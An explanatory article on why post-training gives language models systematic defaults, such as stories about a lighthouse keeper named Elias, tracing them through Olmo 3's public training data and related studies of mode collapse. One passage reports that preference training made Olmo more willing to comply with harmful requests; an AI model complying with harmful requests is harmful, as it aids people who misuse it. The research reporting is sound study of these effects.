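# Why post-training can introduce systematic preferences that pretraining data does not contain

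## The stages of training and what a default preference is

Developers train a large language model in several stages, and its response to an open request such as "Write a story" depends on how many of them it has completed. After the first stage, pretraining, the model has learned only to continue text. It may treat the request as part of a school worksheet and add "Draw a picture of your family", or it may begin a story in nearly any genre and voice. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) includes a real example in which GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, produced more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity and the big bang.

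The later stages of training, called post-training, turn a model into an assistant such as ChatGPT. A model that has gone through them often writes nearly the same story each time it is asked for one. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) reports on 20,000 stories collected from four current assistants. Slightly more than half contained a lighthouse, often with a keeper named Elias, although nobody had asked for a lighthouse and lighthouses are rare both in novels and on the web. Much of the research on habits like this one looks for the cause in post-training.

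### A model as a distribution over continuations

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole continuation y after a prompt x is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The software generates text by drawing one token at random according to the probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. The model therefore defines a distribution over all possible answers to a prompt such as "Write a story", and each request draws one of them.

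A setting called temperature, T, reshapes the distribution before each draw. It replaces each probability pᵢ with pᵢ^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model gives three names for a heroine probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. At a temperature of 0.5 they become about 78, 20 and 2 percent, and at a temperature of 2 about 47, 33 and 19 percent. Near zero, the software always picks the top name. Temperature never changes the ranking of the names, so it has a limited effect on a preference that training has built in.

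### From pretraining to a finished assistant

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of the training stages because its developers released the data and intermediate versions from every stage.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and encyclopedia articles. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of document.

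Mid-training continues the pretraining task on different text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines it as an intermediate phase that mixes general text with more specialised material, often code, mathematics and instruction-formatted data. Olmo 3 was trained on 100 billion tokens at this stage, followed by a short phase on long documents. The result is the base model, which is the model before post-training.

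In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce example answers to prompts, so it comes to answer requests in the format and manner of those examples. The training error usually counts only the answer's tokens, not the prompt's (*Position*, 2025). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that SFT for Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, used about 2.3 million examples from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

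Preference data comes from human or AI judges who see two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. This stage produces a dataset but does not change the model. A typical record includes the choice but not the reason for it, so when a judge picks an answer for its accuracy, the record does not show that the answer's tone, length and character names did not affect the choice.

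Developers train a reward model on those choices to predict which answer a judge would prefer. The model can score any new answer, including kinds that no judge ever saw.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty discourages the assistant from moving far from a reference model, usually the SFT model, and a larger coefficient β makes the penalty stronger. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. DPO training for Olmo 3 Think used about 200,000 pairs. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference training as "largely about style of language", with a smaller gain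 in ability.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum or a coding task with tests. Developers often use GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Olmo 3 was trained with a variant of GRPO on about 105,000 prompts, with no KL penalty. This training mainly makes models more reliable on checkable tasks, although Olmo 3's developers also included prompts from areas where no program can check the answer.

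Post-training has traditionally used much less compute and data than pretraining. OpenAI said that post-training InstructGPT, the assistant it built from GPT-3, took less than 2 percent of the compute and data used in pretraining, and argued that so little training mostly "unlocks" abilities the model already has. Unlike a new ability, a favourite name requires no new knowledge, only a shift in probability among names the model can already write.

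### Default, systematic preference and mode collapse

A default is what a model does when the prompt leaves the choice open. If a user asks for a story without specifying a character and the model writes about a lighthouse keeper, the keeper is a default; it would not be one if the user had requested it. A systematic preference is a default that recurs across prompts and repeated samples. The term describes behaviour and implies nothing about whether the model feels or wants anything.

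Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates its answers on one or a few of the many acceptable ones. The name comes from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that could end up repeating a few pictures. Karouzos and colleagues measured the effect in Olmo 3 by drawing 16 stories for each writing prompt and calculating how many were effectively distinct. The result was 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the finished assistants. But an AI judge preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, so the loss of variety came with a gain in quality.

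Preference and collapse often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A model could name a third of its heroines Elara and vary everything else, which is a preference without collapse. It could also collapse without preferring any answer overall, if it gave the same answer every time a prompt was repeated but a different answer to each new prompt.

Both ideas have an early history in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which newer systems have since replaced. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a LessWrong post by a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared the base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a later model that followed instructions. The later model gave almost identical answers to odd questions, often with more than 99 percent probability on each token. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent. The post's original title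 attributed this behavior to RLHF, but a correction said that text-davinci-002 had apparently been trained with a similar method that OpenAI had not yet described. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) collected 4,374 stories from three successive GPT-3 models, using prompts that varied the supposed author's education, ethnicity, gender and other traits. The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, repeatedly used names such as Amara, Rachel and Mary, whatever author the prompt specified. Hamilton suspected too much alignment training, but the study provides limited evidence about the cause because it included no base model and the three models differed in more than one respect.

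### Why a base model has no single taste

Pretraining text comes from millions of writers, many with strong habits of their own. One novelist likes short names and another likes storms. Faced with a prompt that could belong to any of them, a well-trained base model has to spread its probability in proportion to how plausible each writer is. As an idealisation:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(writer | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, writer)

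with the sum running over all the writers who might have produced the prompt. No such list of writers exists inside the model, but the formula describes the behaviour that next-token prediction rewards. *Mysteries of mode collapse* makes the same point with the image of a prompt as a window onto many possible worlds, a different one of which unfolds with each sample.

A mixture of writers can still favor some answers over others. When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bump at 42, a number popular with science fiction readers. That bump is best read as a reflection of the writers. The base model lacks a preference that stays the same when the implied writer changes.

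According to the formula, post-training could produce a default preference in two ways. It could shift the weights toward one kind of writer, so that the model writes as that kind of writer in nearly every context, or it could change what that writer does. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes both in its account, in which pretraining teaches the model to simulate many characters and post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, some of the Assistant's habits could be those of a type of person already in the pretraining data.

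### What "not in the pretraining data" can mean

The claim that pretraining data does not contain a preference is ambiguous, and its different readings call for different evidence.

In the most literal sense, a preference that pretraining data does not contain is a pattern almost absent from the text. The name Elara nearly fits this description. Hamilton and Mimno found it 1,221 times per million words in the generated stories, 1.2 times per million in web fiction, and 0.0 times, after rounding, in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. Researchers can establish this kind of absence only by counting, which requires that developers publish the corpus. Even a pattern with a low rate can occur many times in a large corpus. Hamilton and Mimno give an overall rate of 0.7 occurrences per million words for Olmo 3's pretraining text, and at that rate a corpus of four trillion words would contain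 Elara nearly three million times. That is enough for the model to learn the name, but it doesn't explain why the model uses it so often.

A pattern can also be common in the data as one option among many. Every integer from 0 to 100 appears constantly in ordinary text, yet text-davinci-002, on the random-number prompt above, strongly favoured 97. Counting 97s in the corpus would explain little. The useful test is to give the base model the same prompt and read off its probabilities. Had 97 already been davinci's first choice, post-training would only have needed to sharpen an existing lean. In fact the two models' rankings of the numbers looked unrelated, which points to something beyond sharpening. (Davinci was probably not the exact parent of text-davinci-002, but the likelier parent, code-davinci-002, gave numbers much like davinci's.)

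Finally, the data may contain the pattern only in particular contexts. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 produced an answer saying that there is no one answer and that it is up to the individual. People do write such sentences, but mostly about religion or politics and seldom about insects. To test whether a pattern has spread beyond its usual context, a researcher can give the base model a prompt from that context, such as a cautious advice column on a disputed subject, and see whether the pattern appears at about the same rate as in the assistant. The Conjecture researcher first guessed that the model had learned a tactful formula for controversial questions and was applying it too widely. That explanation seemed insufficient once text-davinci-002 also repeatedly gave the same ending to mock forum stories about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, a genre unlikely to have been part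 of its instruction training.

Someone with access to both the corpus and the base model can distinguish the readings fairly well. A low count in every part of the corpus indicates that the pattern is nearly absent. An ordinary count, together with a modest probability from the base model on the same prompt, indicates that the pattern is one option among many. If the base model almost never produces the pattern on the plain prompt but does so readily when the prompt sets a suitable scene, the pattern is tied to a particular context. Mixed cases are likely, since a name can be rare overall but concentrated in one type of amateur fiction.

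### Assistant text before post-training

These comparisons work best with a base model that has seen no assistant-style text, but such models are becoming scarce. In Olmo 3's mid-training mix, instruction data makes up about 6 percent of the tokens and reasoning traces, most of them from other models, about 8 percent. More than half of the mix is labeled "synthetic" when synthetic mathematics, code and question-answer pairs are included. Chatbot text also influenced the earlier pretraining stage. Ettinger and colleagues selected web pages using a quality filter whose examples of good text included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations, and they repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times.

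Mid-training data can give a base model new habits. Ettinger and colleagues tried mid-training on conversations that kept the special markers chat software uses to separate speakers. The resulting models produced these markers so often that their score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0, largely because the grading program could no longer read the answers. The final data mix separates the turns with blank lines instead.

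*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two late-stage runs from the same checkpoint that differ only in whether 7 percent of the data consists of instructions. The run with instructions scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. *FineInstructions* (2026) uses a pretraining corpus of instruction-answer pairs generated from ordinary documents, which leaves hardly any boundary between pretraining and post-training.

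A preference in a recent base model may therefore have come from assistant text in mid-training, and a comparison that starts from that model will understate the effect of such text. One remedy is to use an older model. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively clean example, because training on other models' output cannot be ruled out for newer base models such as Llama. Another remedy is to use the Olmo 3 checkpoint from before mid-training, which its developers also released, though they had already used the chatbot-trained filter to help select that checkpoint's web pages.

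## A default traced through the data: Elias and the lighthouse

Olmo 3's training data are public, so anyone can count how often a particular name appears in them and compare the count with the model's output. Hamilton and Mimno did this for the lighthouse stories in May 2026. To their knowledge, nobody had previously traced a specific case of mode collapse from a model's output back to its training data.

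The researchers used five short prompts that specify almost nothing, all variants of "Write a story" or "Tell me a story". They sent each one 1,000 times to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think. The resulting 20,000 stories total 12.8 million words and cost 180 dollars to generate. They picked small models to get more stories for the money, and they report that larger models from the same families behave similarly. Claude titled 56 percent of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

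### Choosing the eleven words

The study's main result is that 88.3 percent of the stories contain at least one of 11 words. To find these words, Hamilton and Mimno had another model, GPT-5.4-nano, list the first names, settings and occupations in each story, and they checked that every listed phrase occurred in the text. They split the phrases into single words and, for each story, kept the word in each category that was most frequent across the whole collection. They then dropped words that fewer than two of the four models used, as well as entries that made no sense. This left 663 candidates: 71 names, 247 places and 345 occupations.

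They then measured how many stories the list covered as it grew. The first few words cover many stories, and later ones add little. They chose the cutoff with changepoint analysis, a statistical method that finds where a curve's behaviour changes. The resulting "core" consists of three names (Elias, Mara, Elara), seven occupations (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor, conductor) and one place (lighthouse). "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2 percent of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1 percent, "Elias" in 26.5 percent, "Mara" in 16.7 percent and "Elara" in 13.1 percent. The other six occupations each appear in between 1.9 and 6.6 percent. Adding 50 more words to the list raises coverage to 98 percent.

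Words picked for being frequent in one collection are usually rarer in others, so these words were bound to be somewhat more frequent in the stories than in human writing. "Baker" and "mayor" are only about seven or eight times as frequent in the stories as in published novels. But "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent and "lighthouse" about 550 times, far more than picking words this way could produce.

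### A shared lighthouse and different names

The paper's abstract reports little difference between models, which holds for the core as a whole but not for the names. Elias appears mainly in Gemini's writing, at 10,752 occurrences per million words, against about 900 for both GPT and Olmo and 9 for Claude. Mara appears mainly in GPT's (10,718 per million) and Elara in Olmo's (6,626). The rates in the paper's appendix imply that Gemini wrote less than a fifth of the words in the collection but about three quarters of the occurrences of Elias. The lighthouse is common in all four models' writing. Even GPT, which uses the word least, writes it 1,328 times per million words, compared with 5.5 in novels.

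*The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) also finds that favourite names depend on the model. Brzozowski and Chung asked successive versions of commercial models to invent experts, with 30 prompts for each version and type of request. Aris Thorne appeared in up to 93 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. Elena Vasquez appeared in 66 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's biographies of a single expert but in only 6 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. A drop like this between versions of one product probably results partly from how the developer trained each version. Brzozowski and Chung infer that Anthropic actively suppressed the name, but a change in the training data could have had the same effect by accident.

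Hamilton and Mimno studied only English. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German, mostly to test ways of reducing repeated names. Their prompts were also less open, since each story had to include five specified pictograms in order. Elara and Elias still ranked among the five most frequent names in all four languages, and Elias came first in each language for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Popularity among parents does not explain the names in the stories. In English, Spanish and German, none of the top five names in the stories was among the top five in the birth registers. In French, Leo topped both lists, but it made up 16.6 percent of the generated characters and 0.7 percent of births.

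The sameness extends beyond vocabulary. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Hatzel, 2026) used human and automatic judgements of narrative similarity and found that stories from 10 models resembled one another more than human-written stories did.

### Following one name through the corpora

Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of the core words by comparing rates per million words, which count every mention. The share of stories containing a word can rank the words differently. Mara occurs about twice as often as Elias per million words but appears in fewer stories, because a story about Mara uses her name about 20 times on average, compared with about 6 times for Elias.

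The name Elias occurs 2.7 times per million words in the 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021. To measure the name's rate in the training data, Hamilton and Mimno trained a classifier to separate fiction from other text. Elias occurs 4.0 times per million words in the fiction the classifier found in Olmo 3's pretraining data, 52.7 times in the 78,958 stories it found in the post-training data, and 2,428 times in the 20,000 generated stories.

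Elias is therefore about 13 times as frequent in post-training fiction as in pretraining fiction, and about 46 times as frequent in the generated stories as in post-training fiction. The second figure compares the output of four models with the training data of one, Olmo. Olmo's own stories contain Elias 893 times per million words, about 17 times the rate in post-training fiction.

The same calculation for other core words gives very different results. The rates below are per million words, and the last column is Olmo's rate divided by the rate in its post-training fiction.

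| Word | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction | Olmo's own stories | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 | × 17 |
| Elara | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 | × 61 |
| Mara | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 | × 4 |
| lighthouse | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 | × 194 |
| keeper | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 | × 71 |
| conductor | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 | × 0.1 |

The last column ranges from a 194-fold rise for "lighthouse" to an eightfold fall for "conductor". It would be roughly constant if Olmo simply exaggerated whatever was frequent in its post-training stories. Elara is 90 times as frequent in post-training fiction as in pretraining fiction, so the post-training data look like a plausible source for the name. They look like a much less plausible source for the lighthouse, because its rate only doubles there and "keeper" is rarer than in pretraining fiction.

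The classifier makes the measured rate uncertain. In a test with equal amounts of fiction and non-fiction, a quarter of the passages it labelled as fiction were something else, and the error could be larger in post-training data full of mathematics and code. Such mistakes lower the measured rate, because non-fiction hardly ever mentions Elias. If a quarter of the words labelled as fiction were non-fiction, the true rate would be about 70 per million and the last step would be about 13-fold instead of 17-fold, which still needs an explanation.

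### Core stories at each stage of post-training

Of the 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053 (just under 4 percent) contain at least one core word. The share is 3.0 percent in the SFT data, 8.0 percent in the DPO data, and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data. These percentages measure different things, so the increase does not by itself show that a preference strengthens at each stage.

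SFT is the simplest case, because the model learns to reproduce the stories it sees. The SFT data contains most of the core stories, with 2,092 compared with 548 in the DPO data and 370 in the reinforcement learning data. These add up to 3,010, slightly short of the paper's total of 3,053. The 3.0 percent is not far above what human writers produce. The paper's appendix includes counts for 272,600 stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where amateurs write fiction in response to prompts, and at most 1.4 percent of those contain a core word. "Mayor" appears in more of them than any other core word. A mayor or a baker is enough to make a story count as core, so the paper's description of all 3,053 as "lighthouse" stories is too broad.

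In the DPO data, Hamilton and Mimno counted Elias only in the preferred answer of each pair. A pair with Elias in both answers does little to train the model to use the name more, so finding out whether the data favour Elias would require counting the rejected answers too. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller relative, Qwen3 0.6B. Human raters did not choose between the answers, so their typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar text, could have affected this stage only through the training of the Qwen models.

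The reinforcement learning data consist mainly of prompts, together with the checks or reference answers used to score the model's own attempts, so a core word in a prompt is not part of a story for the model to copy. The 10.9 percent also seems to come almost entirely from one dataset of prompts with several checkable constraints, such as rules about format. Of its 1,650 stories, 20.4 percent contain a core word, compared with 1.9 percent of the 1,751 stories in a general mix. Together, these two sources account for all of the stage's core stories, about 370. The high figure therefore reflects the contents of one dataset and is weak evidence that reinforcement learning favours lighthouses.

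### What the paper claims about the cause

According to the abstract, the core words are rare in literature and pretraining data but occur in preference data that all current models have probably used. The body of the paper concludes that how often the words occur in pretraining or post-training data cannot explain how often the stories appear. The two statements are compatible, since a model can learn a name from a few examples and then use it far more often than it appears in the training data. Someone who read only the abstract might conclude that preference data caused the habit, but most of the core stories are in the SFT data. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite the paper as having fully attributed the pattern to its source documents, which overstates the result.

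The claim about all current models is also an inference. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have not published the training data for the three commercial models, so the corpus comparison applies only to Olmo. Hamilton explained the connection more fully to a reporter in *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (Cole, 2026), pointing to WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, 166 of which contain the name Elias. According to Hamilton, models trained on WildChat copied the style of those stories, and developers then spread it by using the models to write new training data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes an example of how a training set can pass on the name. A user asks for a spooky story about a lighthouse keeper, and the assistant names him Elias.

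This account could explain why competing companies' models share a lighthouse, but the route must be less direct for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues kept the users' prompts from WildChat and had DeepSeek-R1 write new answers for the SFT data, so an Elias in one of those answers came from DeepSeek-R1 or the user's prompt, not directly from ChatGPT. The account also doesn't explain why the name became more common, because copying alone would pass it on at about its original rate, which was only 166 conversations in a million.

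### The conjecture about safe stories

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that the increase comes from caution. When they sorted Olmo's post-training stories by topic, they found a great deal of fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, along with crude humour and sexual content. Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 WildChat conversations. Over a third involved fiction, and users were especially drawn to fan fiction and erotica. If alignment training teaches a model to avoid copyrighted characters and adult material, most of the stories it has seen become poor examples to follow, while a gentle tale about an old man and his lamp remains acceptable. Hamilton and Mimno present this as speculation and leave testing it to future work.

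An observation by Olmo's developers fits the conjecture. In an intermediate version of the general chat data for reinforcement learning, Ettinger and colleagues found 1,284 appearances of Natsuki and 1,243 of Monika, two characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*. Outside the top six, no character appeared more than 60 times. They then limited each character to 10 appearances in that dataset, but describe no such limit for the SFT data, which also draw on WildChat. Olmo writes about Elara, although Natsuki would have been a strong candidate if frequency alone determined the default.

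A simpler explanation is that users who got a story about Natsuki had usually asked for one. The corpus rates include stories written for every kind of request, while the experiment used only requests that specified nothing. Suppose 200 of the 78,958 stories were responses to a bare "Write a story" and half of those 200 had a lighthouse. The overall rate would be tiny, but a model that had learned the data accurately would still put a lighthouse in half its answers to that prompt. Nobody has published the actual number of lighthouses in responses to such prompts, although the data needed to count them are public.

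The conjecture also doesn't easily explain the size of the increase. If a model dropped every unsuitable story and kept the rest in their original proportions, the frequency of a word found only in suitable stories would be multiplied by one divided by the suitable share. A 17-fold rise for Elias would require about 6 percent of the fiction to be suitable. The 194-fold rise for "lighthouse" would require about 0.5 percent, which is hard to believe of a collection that includes plenty of generic fiction. Avoiding risky material might account for part of the effect, but some further process would have to explain why lighthouses are favoured over other harmless settings, and why Gemini defaults to Elias and GPT to Mara when both names are equally harmless.

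Evidence from Olmo's preference training also complicates the idea. The interpretability company Goodfire studied the same public data, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) summarised the results in September. Preference training made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests, including those presented as fiction, and more willing to write a genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. So this stage of training did not push Olmo away from unsuitable stories in general. However, the finding concerns stories that users ask for, and a model could become more willing to write those while still choosing safe subjects when users don't specify one.

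### The experiment nobody has run

Finding a word in both the training data and the output shows that the model could have learned it from that data. To show that it did, researchers would have to change the data and retrain the model. They could remove the 3,053 core stories from Olmo's post-training data, for example, and count how many of the new model's stories mention lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno did not do this, and their collection has no stories from Olmo's base model or from the checkpoints between stages, so it cannot show when the pattern appeared.

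Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* shows that such experiments are feasible. It introduces a method for predicting which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen and tracing them to the responsible examples. According to Ai2, the researchers traced part of the rise in harmful compliance to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with the request and the rejected answer discouraged it. They then changed the training and measured the effect.

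Removing the core stories might not remove the lighthouse. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, an Alignment Forum post, tested filtering on 25,000 SFT examples. It scored each example for how likely it was to contribute to an unwanted behaviour, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained from an Olmo checkpoint taken after mid-training, and compared the result with random removal. Filtering worked much worse than expected. It can fail because many examples each contribute a little to the behaviour, or because the model had already learned it before SFT. If lighthouses survived the removal of the core stories, sampling the base model with the same five prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

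## Supervised fine-tuning: copying examples and adopting an assistant character

About two thirds of the core stories in Olmo's post-training data are in the SFT set, so copying could explain part of the lighthouse habit. How much of a habit a model copies depends on what the SFT loss rewards. Experiments in 2026 also found that SFT can produce habits that none of the examples seems to teach.

### The loss and its ideal solution

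For a prompt x and an example answer y of n tokens, the SFT loss is

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

The cross-entropy loss for an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. It is zero if the model is certain to write exactly that answer, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all the examples.

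The fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the examples for that prompt, so an answer that is the only example gets a probability of one. Suppose ten stories answer the same prompt, and the hero is Elias in five, Anna in three and Tom in two. A model that gives the names 50, 30 and 20 percent has an average loss of 1.03 on the name. A model that gives Elias 90 percent and the others 5 percent each has a loss of 1.55, so in this case the loss penalises collapse onto one name.

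Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) work through a single training step in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. A model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. The step raises the score of the target token, the one in the example, by one minus its current probability, and lowers each other token's score by that token's current probability. Both changes are multiplied by the learning rate. If four tokens had probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the third were the target, a step at a learning rate of one would change their scores by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1, and their probabilities would become about 26, 22, 43 and 9 percent.

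Li and colleagues object that this rule lowers the probability of every alternative, even sensible ones. Training on "I like coffee" makes "tea" less likely in the same place. The rule also keeps pushing the example's wording toward certainty, so enough repetitions leave the alternatives with almost no probability.

Both objections apply most strongly when there is only one target. When examples continue the same text with different tokens, they push the model's scores in different directions. The average change in a token's score is proportional to its share of the examples minus the model's current probability for it, so the average change is zero when the two are equal. With one answer per prompt, the loss does drive a model toward a single path and so to mode collapse, as *SED-SFT* (2026) describes, but that description isn't true of the loss in general.

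### Why fine-tuning usually narrows the output

Most SFT datasets have one answer per prompt. This matters less on the first pass through the data, because thousands of similar prompts have different answers and the model generalises across them. On later passes, the model is trained on the same pairs again and can reduce the loss by memorising which answer belongs to which prompt.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argue that the narrowing occurs because a model trained on a small dataset fits the dominant patterns and neglects the rare ones, and because it loses some of the variety it learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned nine models, mainly on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers, or on mathematics problems, and report that the range of outputs narrowed. Three of the nine had completed only pretraining,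 so earlier alignment training cannot explain the result in those models. In some model lineages, however, Karouzos and colleagues found that variety dropped most during DPO, not SFT.

The source of the answers matters as much as their number. Olmo 3 Think learned from the answers of two teacher models. Ideally, a model trained on such a dataset would reproduce its teachers' distribution of answers, including their defaults. More answers from the same teachers would only make it match them more closely.

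### The chat template as a cue

SFT examples also share a format, the chat template, which uses special markers to separate the speakers. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested how the template affects the variety of a model's answers. They gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without the template, across nine tasks. For most tasks, they collected ten answers to each of 512 prompts and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

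The plain prompt gave more varied answers than the templated one in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one story-completion task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's diversity score was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. When the researchers asked for a random news item 1,024 times, the templated prompt produced mostly science stories, while the plain one also produced sport, health and politics. Raising the temperature increased variety less with the template than without it. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", recovered only part of the lost variety.

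To see whether the template itself was responsible, Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B without one. They describe the result as on par with removing the template only at the time of use, but the gain in variety was about four fifths as large on one of three story tasks and less than a third as large on the other two.

The remaining gain probably comes from the mismatch between training and use. A model that has learned to answer in one format behaves more like its base model when a request uses another. Test scores from the same experiment support this explanation. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the base model scored 26 percent and the fine-tuned model scored 39 percent with its template, but only 24 percent without it. On a test of instruction following, the corresponding scores were 18, 31 and 16 percent. Without the template, the model lost both the narrowing and much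 of the skill it had gained from SFT.

The template is therefore partly a cue for everything the model learned during SFT. Every chat request contains the template, so a habit learned from one kind of example can appear in answers to quite different requests.

### Enough varied data can correct the variety

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that SFT has no built-in tendency toward collapse. They measure variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

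C(p) = Σ p(a)²

with the sum running over all possible answers a. For the three heroes at 50, 30 and 20 percent, C is 0.38. The collision ratio R divides the model's collision probability by that of the target population. A ratio of one means that the model is as varied as the target, and a ratio of two means that it offers half as many effective choices. The model that gave Elias 90 percent would have an R of about 2.1.

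Their theory separates the expected error into three parts. Variation between training runs and the squared average error always push R up. The third part depends on whether the model's errors favour answers that are already common in the target, and it can push R either way. They also prove a limit on the gap between a model q and its target p:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

Here KL(p‖q) is how much the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss on the target. As training brings the loss closer to that minimum, the difference in variety must shrink toward zero.

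The researchers first tested the theory on two artificial languages with known probabilities, training 10,000 small models on each. Some models were too repetitive and others too varied. The researchers then fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, each with at most about four billion parameters, on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a respondent's age, sex, education and other traits and asked the model to choose one of the listed options. Before this training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to one, but small amounts of data made it worse, raising its ratio on the General Social Survey to 2.2 before it recovered. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10 percent of the human level on all three surveys.

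Skobelev and colleagues found a similar result when they compared the structure of the models' programs with that of accepted solutions written by people for contest problems. Two Qwen models began with too much variety, at 0.74 and 0.84, and ended at 0.92 and 1.00. Two Gemma models began at 1.04 and 1.64, and both ended at 0.97. The starting figures for Qwen are less reliable because the measure ignores invalid Python programs, and only 13.5 percent of one model's programs were valid before training.

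This is good evidence that the loss can preserve variety when the data have it. But the survey data are close to the ideal case, because each answer is a single letter and at least 60 people in a demographic group answered each question the researchers evaluated. An assistant's SFT data usually have one long answer per prompt, often written by another model. The theoretical limit is also of little use for long answers, because small errors at each token add up. And a ratio of one shows only that the model matches its target, so a model fine-tuned on a teacher that always writes about lighthouses could achieve it.

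### Traits that no example seems to teach

Copying and narrowing both begin with something in the examples. In the experiment behind *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, J Rosser, Dohun Lee and their colleagues tried to find the examples responsible for particular habits and often failed. They chose seven behaviours that separate Olmo's SFT model from the mid-trained model it came from:

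- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

To save computation, the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter model and only about 1 percent of the full SFT set, and they trained only a small set of added weights. They tested each behaviour with 100 questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers. Each filtering run removed the top 10 or 25 percent of the suspected examples. One ranking of suspects came from an AI judge that read every example. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. A third used changes in those activations, and a fourth used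 EK-FAC, an estimate of each example's influence on the model.

For six of the seven behaviours, removing the suspect examples generally worked no better than removing the same number at random. This was surprising for the phrase "your feelings are valid", because only about 0.2 percent of the examples, or roughly 50, contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Yet removing 2,500 suspect examples did not make the model use the phrase any less. Removing the probe's suspects did seem to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that retrained model also scored like the mid-trained one on every other behaviour, so the training had probably failed to turn it into an assistant.

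Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours, including both-sides answers and the liberal lean, though bold text and validation of feelings appeared less strongly. In another test, Rosser, Lee and colleagues deleted every bold marker from the training data, and the retrained model still used bold in as large a share of its answers as before.

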